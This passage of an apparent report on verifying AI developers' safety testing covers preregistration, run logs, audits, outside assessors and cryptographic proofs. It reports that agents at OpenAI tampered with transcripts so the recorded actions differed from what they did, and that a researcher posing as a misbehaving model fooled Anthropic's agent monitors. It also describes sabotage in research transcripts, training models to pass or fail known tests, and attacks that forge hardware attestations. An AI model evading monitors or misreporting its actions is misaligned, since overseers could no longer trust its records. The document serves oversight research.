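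The network recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run. The team should add the label before the run starts, because otherwise it could label a worrying final run as debugging. If someone changes a label through Inspect's editing function, Inspect keeps the original, so the change remains visible. The network also advises evaluators who find a fault to document it, decide whether it justifies rerunning part of the test, and record what they did.

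### Registering the plan before testing

The register shows that the team cancelled run 31-5, but a reader can't tell from it how many runs the team had promised. For that, the team has to file a plan before it tests. The plan for Larch 3 might contain these commitments:

- The team will make three final runs, each with ten attempts at the same 40 tasks, and will use the same scorer throughout.
- It will end each attempt at 10 million tokens and stop testing after three finished runs.
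- If the average success rate is 15 per cent or more, the developer will apply stronger safeguards before release.
- If a run crashes, the team will repeat it and publish the partial result as well.
- If fewer than three runs finish, the developer will not claim that the model is below the threshold.

The last two commitments cover events that nobody wants to plan for. Without them, the team would have to decide what to do after seeing some of the results. The network's definition of preregistration also includes reviewing and approving draft reports of the results before the evaluators start working with the model. To write a draft with blanks for the numbers, the team has to decide what it will say if the score is high.

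*Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that generates personalised content, is a small example from outside safety testing. The study fixed the dataset, scoring rules and stopping criteria in advance, limited how many times the system could be modified, and kept every failed attempt. Once the final dataset had been seen, it could not be used to tune the system and then presented as fresh evidence. A limit on modifications would also suit danger tests.

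When a plan has to change, the team should leave the original untouched and add a dated amendment that states who wrote it, the reason for the change, and which results the writer had already seen. Suppose the Larch team raised its token limit from 10 million to 50 million on 12 October because the model was still making progress on the practice tasks when it ran out of tokens. The team had no final results yet, and the change made a high score more likely, so a reader has little reason to be suspicious. When the team cancelled the third run on 20 October, it already knew that the second had reached 17.5 per cent. The team may really have been short of computing power, but a reader who knows the order of events will want evidence of that.

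Researchers who study AI already publish amendments of this kind. *Frontier Lag*, the audit of capability claims in academic papers, registered its analysis plan with the Open Science Framework, a public archive, and lists its departures from the plan in a separate section. The plan's time stamp is earlier than the first public version of the paper, which rules out rewriting the plan after publication but doesn't by itself prove that the plan came before the analysis.

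Outsiders may likewise suspect that a developer tested a model privately, saw the scores and then registered a plan to suit those scores. The developer can reduce this suspicion by registering the plan before it finishes training the checkpoint, because nobody can have tested weights that didn't exist yet. The team may still have learned a lot from earlier checkpoints.

Standards for published reports only weakly encourage developers to commit in advance to how they will interpret results. McCaslin and colleagues give a report full credit for naming the results that would have changed a conclusion only if it also states whether the developer registered that interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. Reuel and colleagues leave advance commitments out of their database because published documents seldom contain them, and forms full of blank fields would discourage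 people from using it.

### The antidepressant trials

The best evidence that the plan and the register should also exist outside the company comes from medicine. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with accounts of the same research in medical journals.

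| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94 per cent) reported positive results. By the FDA's count, 51 per cent of all 74 trials were positive. Turner and colleagues also calculated the drugs' benefit over placebo in standard deviations, a measure of how much patients' results vary, and got 0.41 from the journals and 0.31 from the FDA's data. The published benefit was therefore about a third too large overall, and between 11 and 69 per cent too large for individual drugs.

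Nobody could have found this by reading the journals more carefully, because a paper about one successful trial contains no trace of an unsuccessful one that the company never published. The missing trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients against 153. According to Turner and colleagues, no existing statistical test can reliably detect selective reporting or rule it out.

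The FDA's files differed from the journals because a company had to register every trial it intended to use in support of a drug and specify the methods in advance. It later had to report the results obtained by those methods and hand over the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians analysed themselves. The list of trials revealed the 23 that were missing from the journals. The registered methods revealed that 11 papers had presented a favourable secondary result as if it were the main one, and nine of those left out the disappointing main result altogether.

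The companies presumably had most of this information already. But a researcher who asked a company for a list of its trials could not have known whether the list was complete. The FDA's list was more trustworthy because the companies had submitted the entries before they knew the results and couldn't withdraw them afterwards. The public also needed access to the list. For the eight older drugs, Turner's team relied on copies of FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

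A developer can imitate this by sending its plan to a regulator or another outside body, followed by each new entry in its register as the entry is made. Sending everything after the tests would be much less convincing, because the developer could remove entries first. The plan can stay confidential if it contains dangerous details, as long as the outside body may later confirm whether the published results match it.

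The comparison with medicine has limits. Drug companies registered their trials because they needed the FDA's approval to sell their drugs, but no AI regulator has required developers to register their tests before releasing a model. A developer can also start hundreds of runs in the time it takes to recruit patients for one trial, so an outside body would receive a far longer list and need software to check it.

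Registering a trial doesn't guarantee that its results will be published honestly. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study of newer antidepressants, found that journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials but only seven of 15 negative ones. The other eight were missing or misreported. This was still better than for the older drugs, where journals accurately reported only three of 36 trials without a positive result. Researchers knew about these problems only because they could compare the journals with the FDA's records.

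### Internal audit

Someone outside the team that ran the tests should also compare the register with what happened. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose that AI companies adopt internal audit, which is standard in banks and listed companies. Internal auditors examine a company's controls and report to its board, so they don't answer to the managers whose work they check.

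Auditors of test records would need to work in two directions. They can trace a published score back to the log, the checkpoint and the plan, which would reveal a wrong number or a misdescribed method. To find omitted tests, they have to start from a list that the testers don't control, such as the jobs the computing system ran, and check that each test appears in the register.

Gomez and colleagues compare auditing the model tests themselves with auditing the systems around them, including logging and access controls. Auditing the tests gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it requires scarce specialists, can delay a release and soon goes out of date. Logging systems change more slowly, and ordinary technology auditors can do much of the work of checking them, so a developer could reasonably start there. These auditors could establish that the team made 30 attempts and published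 all of them, but they probably couldn't judge whether the prompt was any good.

Auditors who work for the company can see its secrets with less risk of a leak, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent but has to receive sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues also cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so the company might have released three more models by the time an annual audit examined a test.

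The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it lets them decide how to arrange it. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing checks on developers covered whether they followed their own safety frameworks. An internal audit mainly informs the board, so the public learns little unless the company publishes the findings or lets an outsider see them.

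### Size, hazards and legal risk

A single Inspect log can take up several gigabytes, although recent versions of the software have cut the size of typical logs from multi-step tests by about nine-tenths. Reading the logs is harder than storing them. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack, they had so much material to review in six days that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that these agents were often unreliable.

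Auditors can choose which transcripts to read. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at attempts that ended close to a limit, successes that came suspiciously quickly, and tasks where repeated attempts had different results. For a claim that a model lacks an ability, the failures deserve the most attention because they may include refusals and broken tools. Software can then search the remaining transcripts for the same faults, though the network advises checking the software's findings against human judgements on a representative sample.

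Some logs are dangerous because they contain a helpful-only model's answers to hazardous questions. Inspect lets people read the top of a log, which lists the model, settings and overall scores, without opening the individual attempts, so the team can separate the dangerous parts from the rest. An auditor could check the budget and the number of attempts from the top of the log alone. For the transcripts, Gomez and colleagues suggest a clean room, a controlled environment in which auditors can inspect sensitive material, with limits on how long they have access and how much they can view.

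Company lawyers may object to keeping such detailed logs because the logs can become evidence against the developer. California has already subpoenaed OpenAI over its tests. Charnock and colleagues note that developers worry about assessors finding improprieties, and recommend agreeing in advance how to redact findings and what to do if a court demands them. But without logs, a developer would struggle to defend itself if, for example, a regulator accused it of inventing a sample count.

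A developer will eventually delete some logs, once any legal retention period has ended. It should set the deletion schedule before testing and follow it regardless of the scores. Deleting the logs of failed attempts after a year and keeping those of successful ones, or the reverse, would introduce the same bias as selective publication.

Complete logs can still be hard to understand. Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent's instructions may come partly from the test, the harness and the company that serves the model, so it can be hard to work out what the agent saw. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that even people with full records of a research project mostly failed to tell honest work from deliberate sabotage. Whenever testers change a prompt, exclude an attempt or stop a run, they can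 help auditors by writing a sentence or two about why, while they still remember.

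## Outside assessors and what they can attest

An outsider who checks a developer's safety work may retest the model, review how the developer tested it, or attest that the developer followed a stated procedure. A developer can call any of these "external evaluation" in a system card. Retesting produces evidence about the model, but only a review or an attestation can support a claim about the developer's process.

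METR retested GPT-5.6 Sol with good access. OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. METR could not tell from these which checkpoint OpenAI had used in its own hacking tests, or how many runs OpenAI had left out. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire, but those answers were the company's own account.

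A reviewer judges whether the developer's method was good enough to support its conclusion. An auditor attests to a specific statement, such as "we made 30 attempts at each challenge on the release candidate", by checking it against the records. A reader should look for both a review and an attestation, because a reviewer could approve an excellent plan that nobody carried out, and an auditor could truthfully confirm that a developer carried out a poor one.

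### What the four assurance levels let an auditor say

In a January 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far people can rely on an audit's conclusions. The table applies these levels to claims about testing, and the costs it lists are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor can say about the developer's tests | Cost |
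|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several checkpoints through an API, and written statements from the company | The documents have no glaring gaps | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of test logs, records of computing use, staff interviews, and models with all safeguards removed | The auditor reproduced a sample of the tests and found no cherry-picking in it | $1 million or more |
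| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, detailed logs, full accounts of computing use, and authority to examine anything | The company has not materially misrepresented its testing | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, several independent audit teams, and unannounced inspections | The same, even if the company is trying hard to deceive the auditors | Several million dollars a year |

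Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice. At that level, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and thought it could be ready by the middle of 2026. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with existing technology.

AAL-2 is the lowest level at which the auditor sees records of the developer's own tests. The paper's example of a conclusion at this level begins, "We independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations". Reproducing a score can't reveal a false count of attempts, so the auditor needs the log to check that count.

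An auditor who checks only a sample of evaluations can also miss the misdescribed ones. Suppose a developer ran 60 evaluations and misdescribed three of them. An auditor who checks ten at random has a 43 per cent chance of picking at least one of the three, and would have to check 38 for a 95 per cent chance. The chance could be zero if the developer chooses which ten to check.

Brundage and colleagues expect audits at the two lower levels to be better at finding mistakes than fraud. Anthropic mistakenly believed that its cyber tests were offline, so an AAL-2 auditor might have caught the error. Sampling transcripts probably wouldn't have revealed it, since only six of 141,006 runs were affected. Asking an engineer to demonstrate that the test machines couldn't reach the internet would have been quicker.

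### What an attestation should disclose

An assurance level describes how much confidence an audit provides, and an access level describes what the developer gave the assessor. In their paper on external access, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three access levels for the EU's Code of Practice. At AL1, assessors can make ordinary queries to the model and receive minimal information about it. At AL2, they can also see some of the model's internal workings and receive substantial information. At AL3, they receive full access to the model and comprehensive information. The information matters more than the model access for checking process claims.

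*Audit Cards*, a 2025 proposal by Staufer, Yang and colleagues, lists six kinds of context that an evaluation report should include: who the auditors were, what they covered, which methods they used, what they had access to, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Without this context, a reader can't tell whether an assessor spent a month examining logs or an afternoon reading slides.

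A useful attestation for an invented model, Larch 3, might read: "We chose ten of the developer's 60 evaluations at random. We traced each published score to its log and checkpoint hash, and compared the register of runs with the computing system's records for October. Two finished runs were missing from the system card. We did not judge the quality of the prompts. The developer paid us and removed nothing from this statement." A reader could object that the sample was small or that the developer paid the auditors, but would know what they had checked.

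### Working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The outsiders with the deepest access so far have used it for other purposes. Charnock and colleagues count METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. One METR researcher tried to defeat some of the software Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. METR (2026) wrote in its June progress report that the researcher, standing in for a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered his or her notes and brainstorming, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same.

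METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI in July and August. They had planned two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to extra visits when questions remained open. They worked through roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, with AI assistance that cost about $400,000. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

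Neither assessment audited ordinary pre-release evaluations, but the one at OpenAI showed why such an audit shouldn't rely on transcripts alone. The investigators estimated that about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used tricks that made the recorded commands and outputs differ from what they had done. An auditor could compare a published claim with such a transcript, find that they match, and attest to something false. Auditors should therefore compare transcripts with records that the model can't alter.

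Two company heads have since promised outside assessors more access. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators with ongoing access, and Sam Altman then promised employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which does not commit their companies to anything.

Anthropic has gone furthest in working with outside assessors. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. At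 OpenAI, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing the company's monitoring of its own agents, work that METR published on 22 October. This work again tested monitoring, not how OpenAI runs its dangerous-capability evaluations.

Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the research centre GovAI, include "evaluation transcripts and elicitation logs" among the documents that embedded assessors could see. They argue that such records can reveal tests that relied on weak attacks or overstated how robust a system was. Assessors could also interview the staff who ran the tests. An engineer may mention a run that someone dropped from the results, even if it appears in no document. But staff may become more guarded when an assessor is present.

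Their proposal is less ambitious about which subjects to cover. At a minimum, they want embedded assessors to examine agent monitoring, agents' permissions and security controls, and whether models are aligned. A developer could meet that minimum without showing anyone the logs of its bioweapons tests. Assessors could check those logs fairly easily if they had the access they are recommended to have, which is the same as that of comparable employees, with the developer required to explain any refusal. But someone would have to include the logs in the assessment's scope.

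### Reviews of a developer's own evidence

The best public example of an outsider correcting a process claim concerns a staff survey. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The model had become too good for most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

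Five of the 16 had first given answers that didn't rule this out. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says the company then disclosed in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50 per cent and one missing answer. Anthropic had disclosed the follow-up in its system card, so a careful reader could have known about the five, but only someone with access to unpublished information could have found the missing answer.

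METR found larger problems in the survey's design. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the answer of an employee who saw a 40 per cent chance of the model qualifying would have counted as evidence that it didn't. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. This creates the same bias as investigating only surprisingly high test scores, because nobody asks the people with reassuring answers whether they misread the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it couldn't check because it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

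METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence outside the original report, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of such automation. METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. METR's agreement therefore doesn't show whether the survey was any good.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the error, so it wrote a second review of the report as it would read after the changes, and published both reviews. In the second, METR found no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence and mentioned the missing answer only in a footnote and an appendix, so someone who skimmed only that review could miss what had been wrong.

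METR's review of the gpt-oss study dealt more directly with elicitation. METR made 17 of the recommendations OpenAI received from outside reviewers, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine of those 17. The figures in METR (2025) add up to eight, probably because METR counted one as only partly addressed. That recommendation was for clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached the High level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR could report this claim but couldn't attest that it was true.

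The transcripts METR received came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that the company had used to try out the method. METR learned about the final experiments on gpt-oss from OpenAI and from the published paper. It could judge the plan and check whether the paper described the changes it had asked for, but it had no logs to confirm that the final runs happened as described.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied on even less material for their later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and they call the review "relatively lightweight".

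| Subject of the review | What METR checked | What it took on trust | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss study | The method, the training data as described, and transcripts from o4-mini | The conduct of the final runs, and the existence of registered thresholds | OpenAI had to approve the post, and had METR remove a comparison with an earlier draft |
| Anthropic's survey on automated research, February 2026 | The questions, the reported results and the reasoning | Summaries of the follow-up conversations | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
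| Anthropic's section on misalignment, August 2026 | The argument in the internal report | The evidence behind the report | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |

Reviewers can also check what a developer has removed from a public document. When Anthropic published its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, it withheld five passages. METR (2026) read them and judged whether the redactions were justified. This check is modest but valuable, because people who have only the public version can't do it themselves.

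Anthropic had also shared drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR acknowledged that it had to assume many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review. Employee-like access should reduce this problem because assessors can look for themselves instead of sending questions, but some of it will remain while the developer decides which systems they may enter.

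### Who pays, who chooses and who redacts

An assessor who depends on a developer for money has a reason to judge it leniently. Brundage and colleagues accept looser rules for short audits, but at AAL-2 they want auditors to have several sources of revenue, and at AAL-3 they want someone other than the audited company to pay.

Funding arrangements for outside assessors vary. METR is a non-profit that accepts donations, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Accenture, a consulting company that helps businesses use AI, is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

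The Accenture arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view, published a month later, that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a large company with many other clients, so it may meet that standard. But a firm that builds a billion-dollar business in partnership with the company it evaluates has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

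The developer usually also chooses the assessor, and often the questions. In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. That was reasonable for a company preparing a release, but it ruled out any advice that the testing needed another two months. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is authorised to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, could choose the assessor instead of management. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, says the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report.

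*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a shared centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

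METR's published work answers part of this. An assessor that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have called the company's evidence inadequate or reported the missing survey answer. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. These disagreements can't show what METR may have missed or softened, though, and Gyges is plainly right that Anthropic could end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiners.

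The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations in its AEF-1 standard. SecureBio uses the standard for its own work. Charnock and colleagues cite the forum for the rule that evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and refuse payments that depend on the result. A SecureBio report that meets these conditions gives readers more reason to trust SecureBio's tests of a model, but not the developer's account of its own biology tests unless SecureBio has examined those too.

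Redaction has become the main way for a developer to limit what readers learn. Amodei has proposed letting companies remove information that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to a third party or a security risk, but not findings because they are unfavourable. In practice, "commercially sensitive" can cover a great deal. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

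METR was allowed to disclose that material had been cut, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That is much better than cutting material without telling readers, but they still can't follow the reasoning from evidence to conclusion. They have to trust METR, which makes its independence matter more.

The same could happen to a report on how tests were run, so before starting work, an assessor should secure a contractual right to publish run counts, token budgets and checkpoint hashes.

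### Secrets, costs and lawsuits

Developers have real reasons to hesitate before giving assessors access. An assessor working in the office may overhear plans for the next model or see unrelated work on a screen. Assessors can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public infrastructure, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. The key was for public models, but a stolen key to an unreleased model without safeguards would be much more serious.

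Charnock and colleagues reply that this concern is a reason to bring assessors inside the company. Assessors can read sensitive logs on company laptops in a supervised room, so the developer doesn't have to send anything over the internet. The developer can limit them to the systems they need, record what they open, and bar them from joining a competitor for a time. Some senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Under similar rules, an assessor might pose less risk to a company's secrets than an engineer who can leave for a rival.

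An audit is less of a burden for a leading developer than for an evaluator. Much of the set-up resembles bringing in a new employee, and even at several times the estimated price, an AAL-2 audit would cost far less than the billion dollars that Anthropic expects to invest. Evaluators are short of qualified people, and anyone who spends three months reading a company's old test logs is unavailable to test its next model. Shared contracts and methods would save some of that time, as would orderly logs, which the developer is responsible for keeping.

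Legal risk is the hardest objection to dismiss. A court may order someone to hand over what an assessor has written. A US federal court made the bank Capital One produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, a developer can avoid creating evidence that could be used against it by refusing assessors. Contracts can require the assessor to warn the developer about a court's demand and ask for confidential treatment, but the evidence still exists. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk, because an assessment gives no assurance if it could never embarrass anyone.

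One possible concession would let a developer block publication after seeing the findings. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but readers would see mostly the favourable reports, as doctors once did with antidepressant trials. In one version, the assessor would still have to disclose the purpose and dates of the work, so readers could at least count the assessments that ended without a published result.

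## Cryptographic and hardware proof that a test was run

An auditor who reads a developer's logs has to trust that nobody altered them and that the recorded runs took place. Cryptography can reduce the need for that trust. It can provide strong evidence that a particular model got a particular score, but much weaker evidence that the developer made no other runs.

Few evaluation tools yet provide cryptographic or hardware proof that a test was run. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, found that none of the three cloud vendors it examined signs evaluation results cryptographically. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) describes a common format for testing AI agents, but its reports are still unsigned files that anyone handling them could edit.

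### Commitments, chained logs and sealed processors

Changing even one character of a file changes its hash, the short fingerprint described earlier, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A developer can therefore make a hash commitment by publishing the hash of a checkpoint, test set or plan. When the developer later reveals the file, anyone can check that it is the same one.

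The developer should add a long random number, called a salt, to a secret plan before hashing it. Suppose the plan is the sentence "Our danger threshold is N per cent." Without a salt, an outsider could hash the sentence with every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which result matches the developer's hash. A hash also doesn't show when the developer computed it, so someone outside the company has to record the date.

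A chained log applies the same idea to a series of entries. Each new hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, eₜ),

where H is the hash function and eₜ is entry number t. If someone edits entry 40 in a log of 400, every hash from the 40th onwards changes. The developer could recompute them all, so the chain is useful only if an outsider already holds a recent hash, a condition that *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) makes explicit. A developer that sends out the latest hash every evening can secretly rewrite only that day's entries.

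*Right to History* (2026) cites a log design, built on a tree of hashes, that needs only 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how outsiders can check what an enclave runs. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private signing key, and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. As the enclave starts, the processor hashes each layer of software and signs the hashes. An outsider who builds the same software from public source code should get the same hashes. Without public code, the outsider would know that the enclave was running some fixed program, but not which one.

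### From commitment to signed result

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for testing a secret model with secret questions. With a commitment step added at the start, it would work like this for the invented model Larch 3:

1. The developer sends an outside registry a salted hash of Larch 3's weights. The evaluator then does the same for the questions, the scoring code and the token limit.
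2. One of them starts an enclave from published software. The enclave creates a fresh pair of encryption keys, and the processor signs a report containing the public key and the software's hash.
3. Both parties check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compare the software's hash with the one they expect.
4. The developer encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can unlock them, and the evaluator does the same with the test.
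5. The enclave checks both against the commitments and runs the test.
6. It produces a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the code, and the parties publish it in a chained log.
7. A reader checks the signature and the hashes without seeing the weights or the questions.

The developer has to commit to the model before seeing the test, because otherwise it could train the model to suit the test. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) chose training data to suit a known test. The resulting model could earn a valid certificate of over 99 per cent accuracy but got less than 30 per cent on fresh questions of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. In a danger test, a developer that knew the questions could do the reverse and train a model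 to fail those exact questions.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small downloadable model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The enclave had limited memory and no graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs large models, so they compressed the weights to 4 bits each. The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on the knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for an uncompressed copy on a GPU.

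The prototype was slow and expensive. The paper reports that running the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as using a GPU, but the prices in its table, $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the enclave and $0.12 for the GPU, differ by a factor of about 48. The 21.7 ratio matches an ordinary processor without an enclave. At 1.84 tokens a second, the prototype would take about ten months to generate 50 million tokens, the limit in some of AISI's cyber tests.

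The protocol can prove that a compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two are equally capable. A danger test on the compressed version could therefore understate what the full model can do. Users of the prototype also have to trust Amazon, which supplies both the secure hardware and the cloud service.

### What has changed since the prototype

Enclaves now work on GPUs, which removes most of the overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of under 7 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for one with 70 billion. Schnabl and colleagues had also listed the inability to use several GPUs together as a limitation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the links between GPUs as well, so a protected model no longer has to fit on one GPU.

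In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a double-blind evaluation of one of its models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it the first such evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing organisation, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unreleased prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test. Google couldn't see the prompts, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. An earlier trial, in 2024, used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

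The pilot was mainly meant to keep the prompts and weights secret. It would be weaker evidence in a dispute about Google's conduct, because Google owned the model, ran the cloud service, and signed and verified the enclave's report. The evaluators also couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model, because Google judged that replacing the proprietary parts would take too much work. Trask and colleagues disclose both problems.

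A signed report is also reliable only if the chip's secrets stay secret. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone fits a device between a computer's memory modules and their slots to extract secrets. It considers a hardware fix unrealistic for now. Both attacks require physical access, which a developer has if it owns the data centre. That requirement is therefore much less reassuring to readers checking the developer's claims than to a customer renting a machine from a large cloud company. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which one generation of AMD server chips derives its signing keys. Someone with such a secret could probably sign reports of tests that never happened.

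### Proofs that rely on mathematics instead of a chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it calculated a model's test results correctly without revealing the model's weights. A reader can check the proof without trusting a chip manufacturer.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of cryptographic proof in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The developer translates the model into a list of arithmetic conditions, runs the test, generates a proof for each output and bundles the proofs together. Each proof includes a hash of the weights, so a reader can check that the same model produced every output. The method hides the weights but reveals the model's general architecture. The simplest kind of bundle also reveals every answer, which would be dangerous in a bioweapons test. A further proof can hide the answers and reveal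 only the overall score, but this takes more computation.

South and colleagues' language model had only 250,000 parameters, yet each proof took about 46 minutes to generate and required a 219-gigabyte key. Checking a proof took less than three seconds. A language model needs a separate proof for each token it writes, so proving a 100-token answer would take more than three days, though several machines could share the work.

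Newer methods can handle far larger models. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. The paper estimates that each proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

These times are sums of separate operations measured on synthetic data, not timings of a complete audit, and they cover a single pass over 512 tokens. Even if longer texts took no more time per token, proving a 50-million-token hacking attempt at 131 seconds per 512 tokens would take one machine about 148 days. The proof would also cover only the model's calculations. Showing that the simulated network responded as recorded would require an enclave or a trusted witness.

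### What each tool leaves unproved

| Tool | What it can prove | What it can't prove | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | The developer had this exact file by a certain date | That the developer used the file in a test | The hash function and whoever recorded the date |
| Chained log | Nobody changed the entries after an outsider received the hash | That the entries were true or complete when someone wrote them | The outsider who holds the hash |
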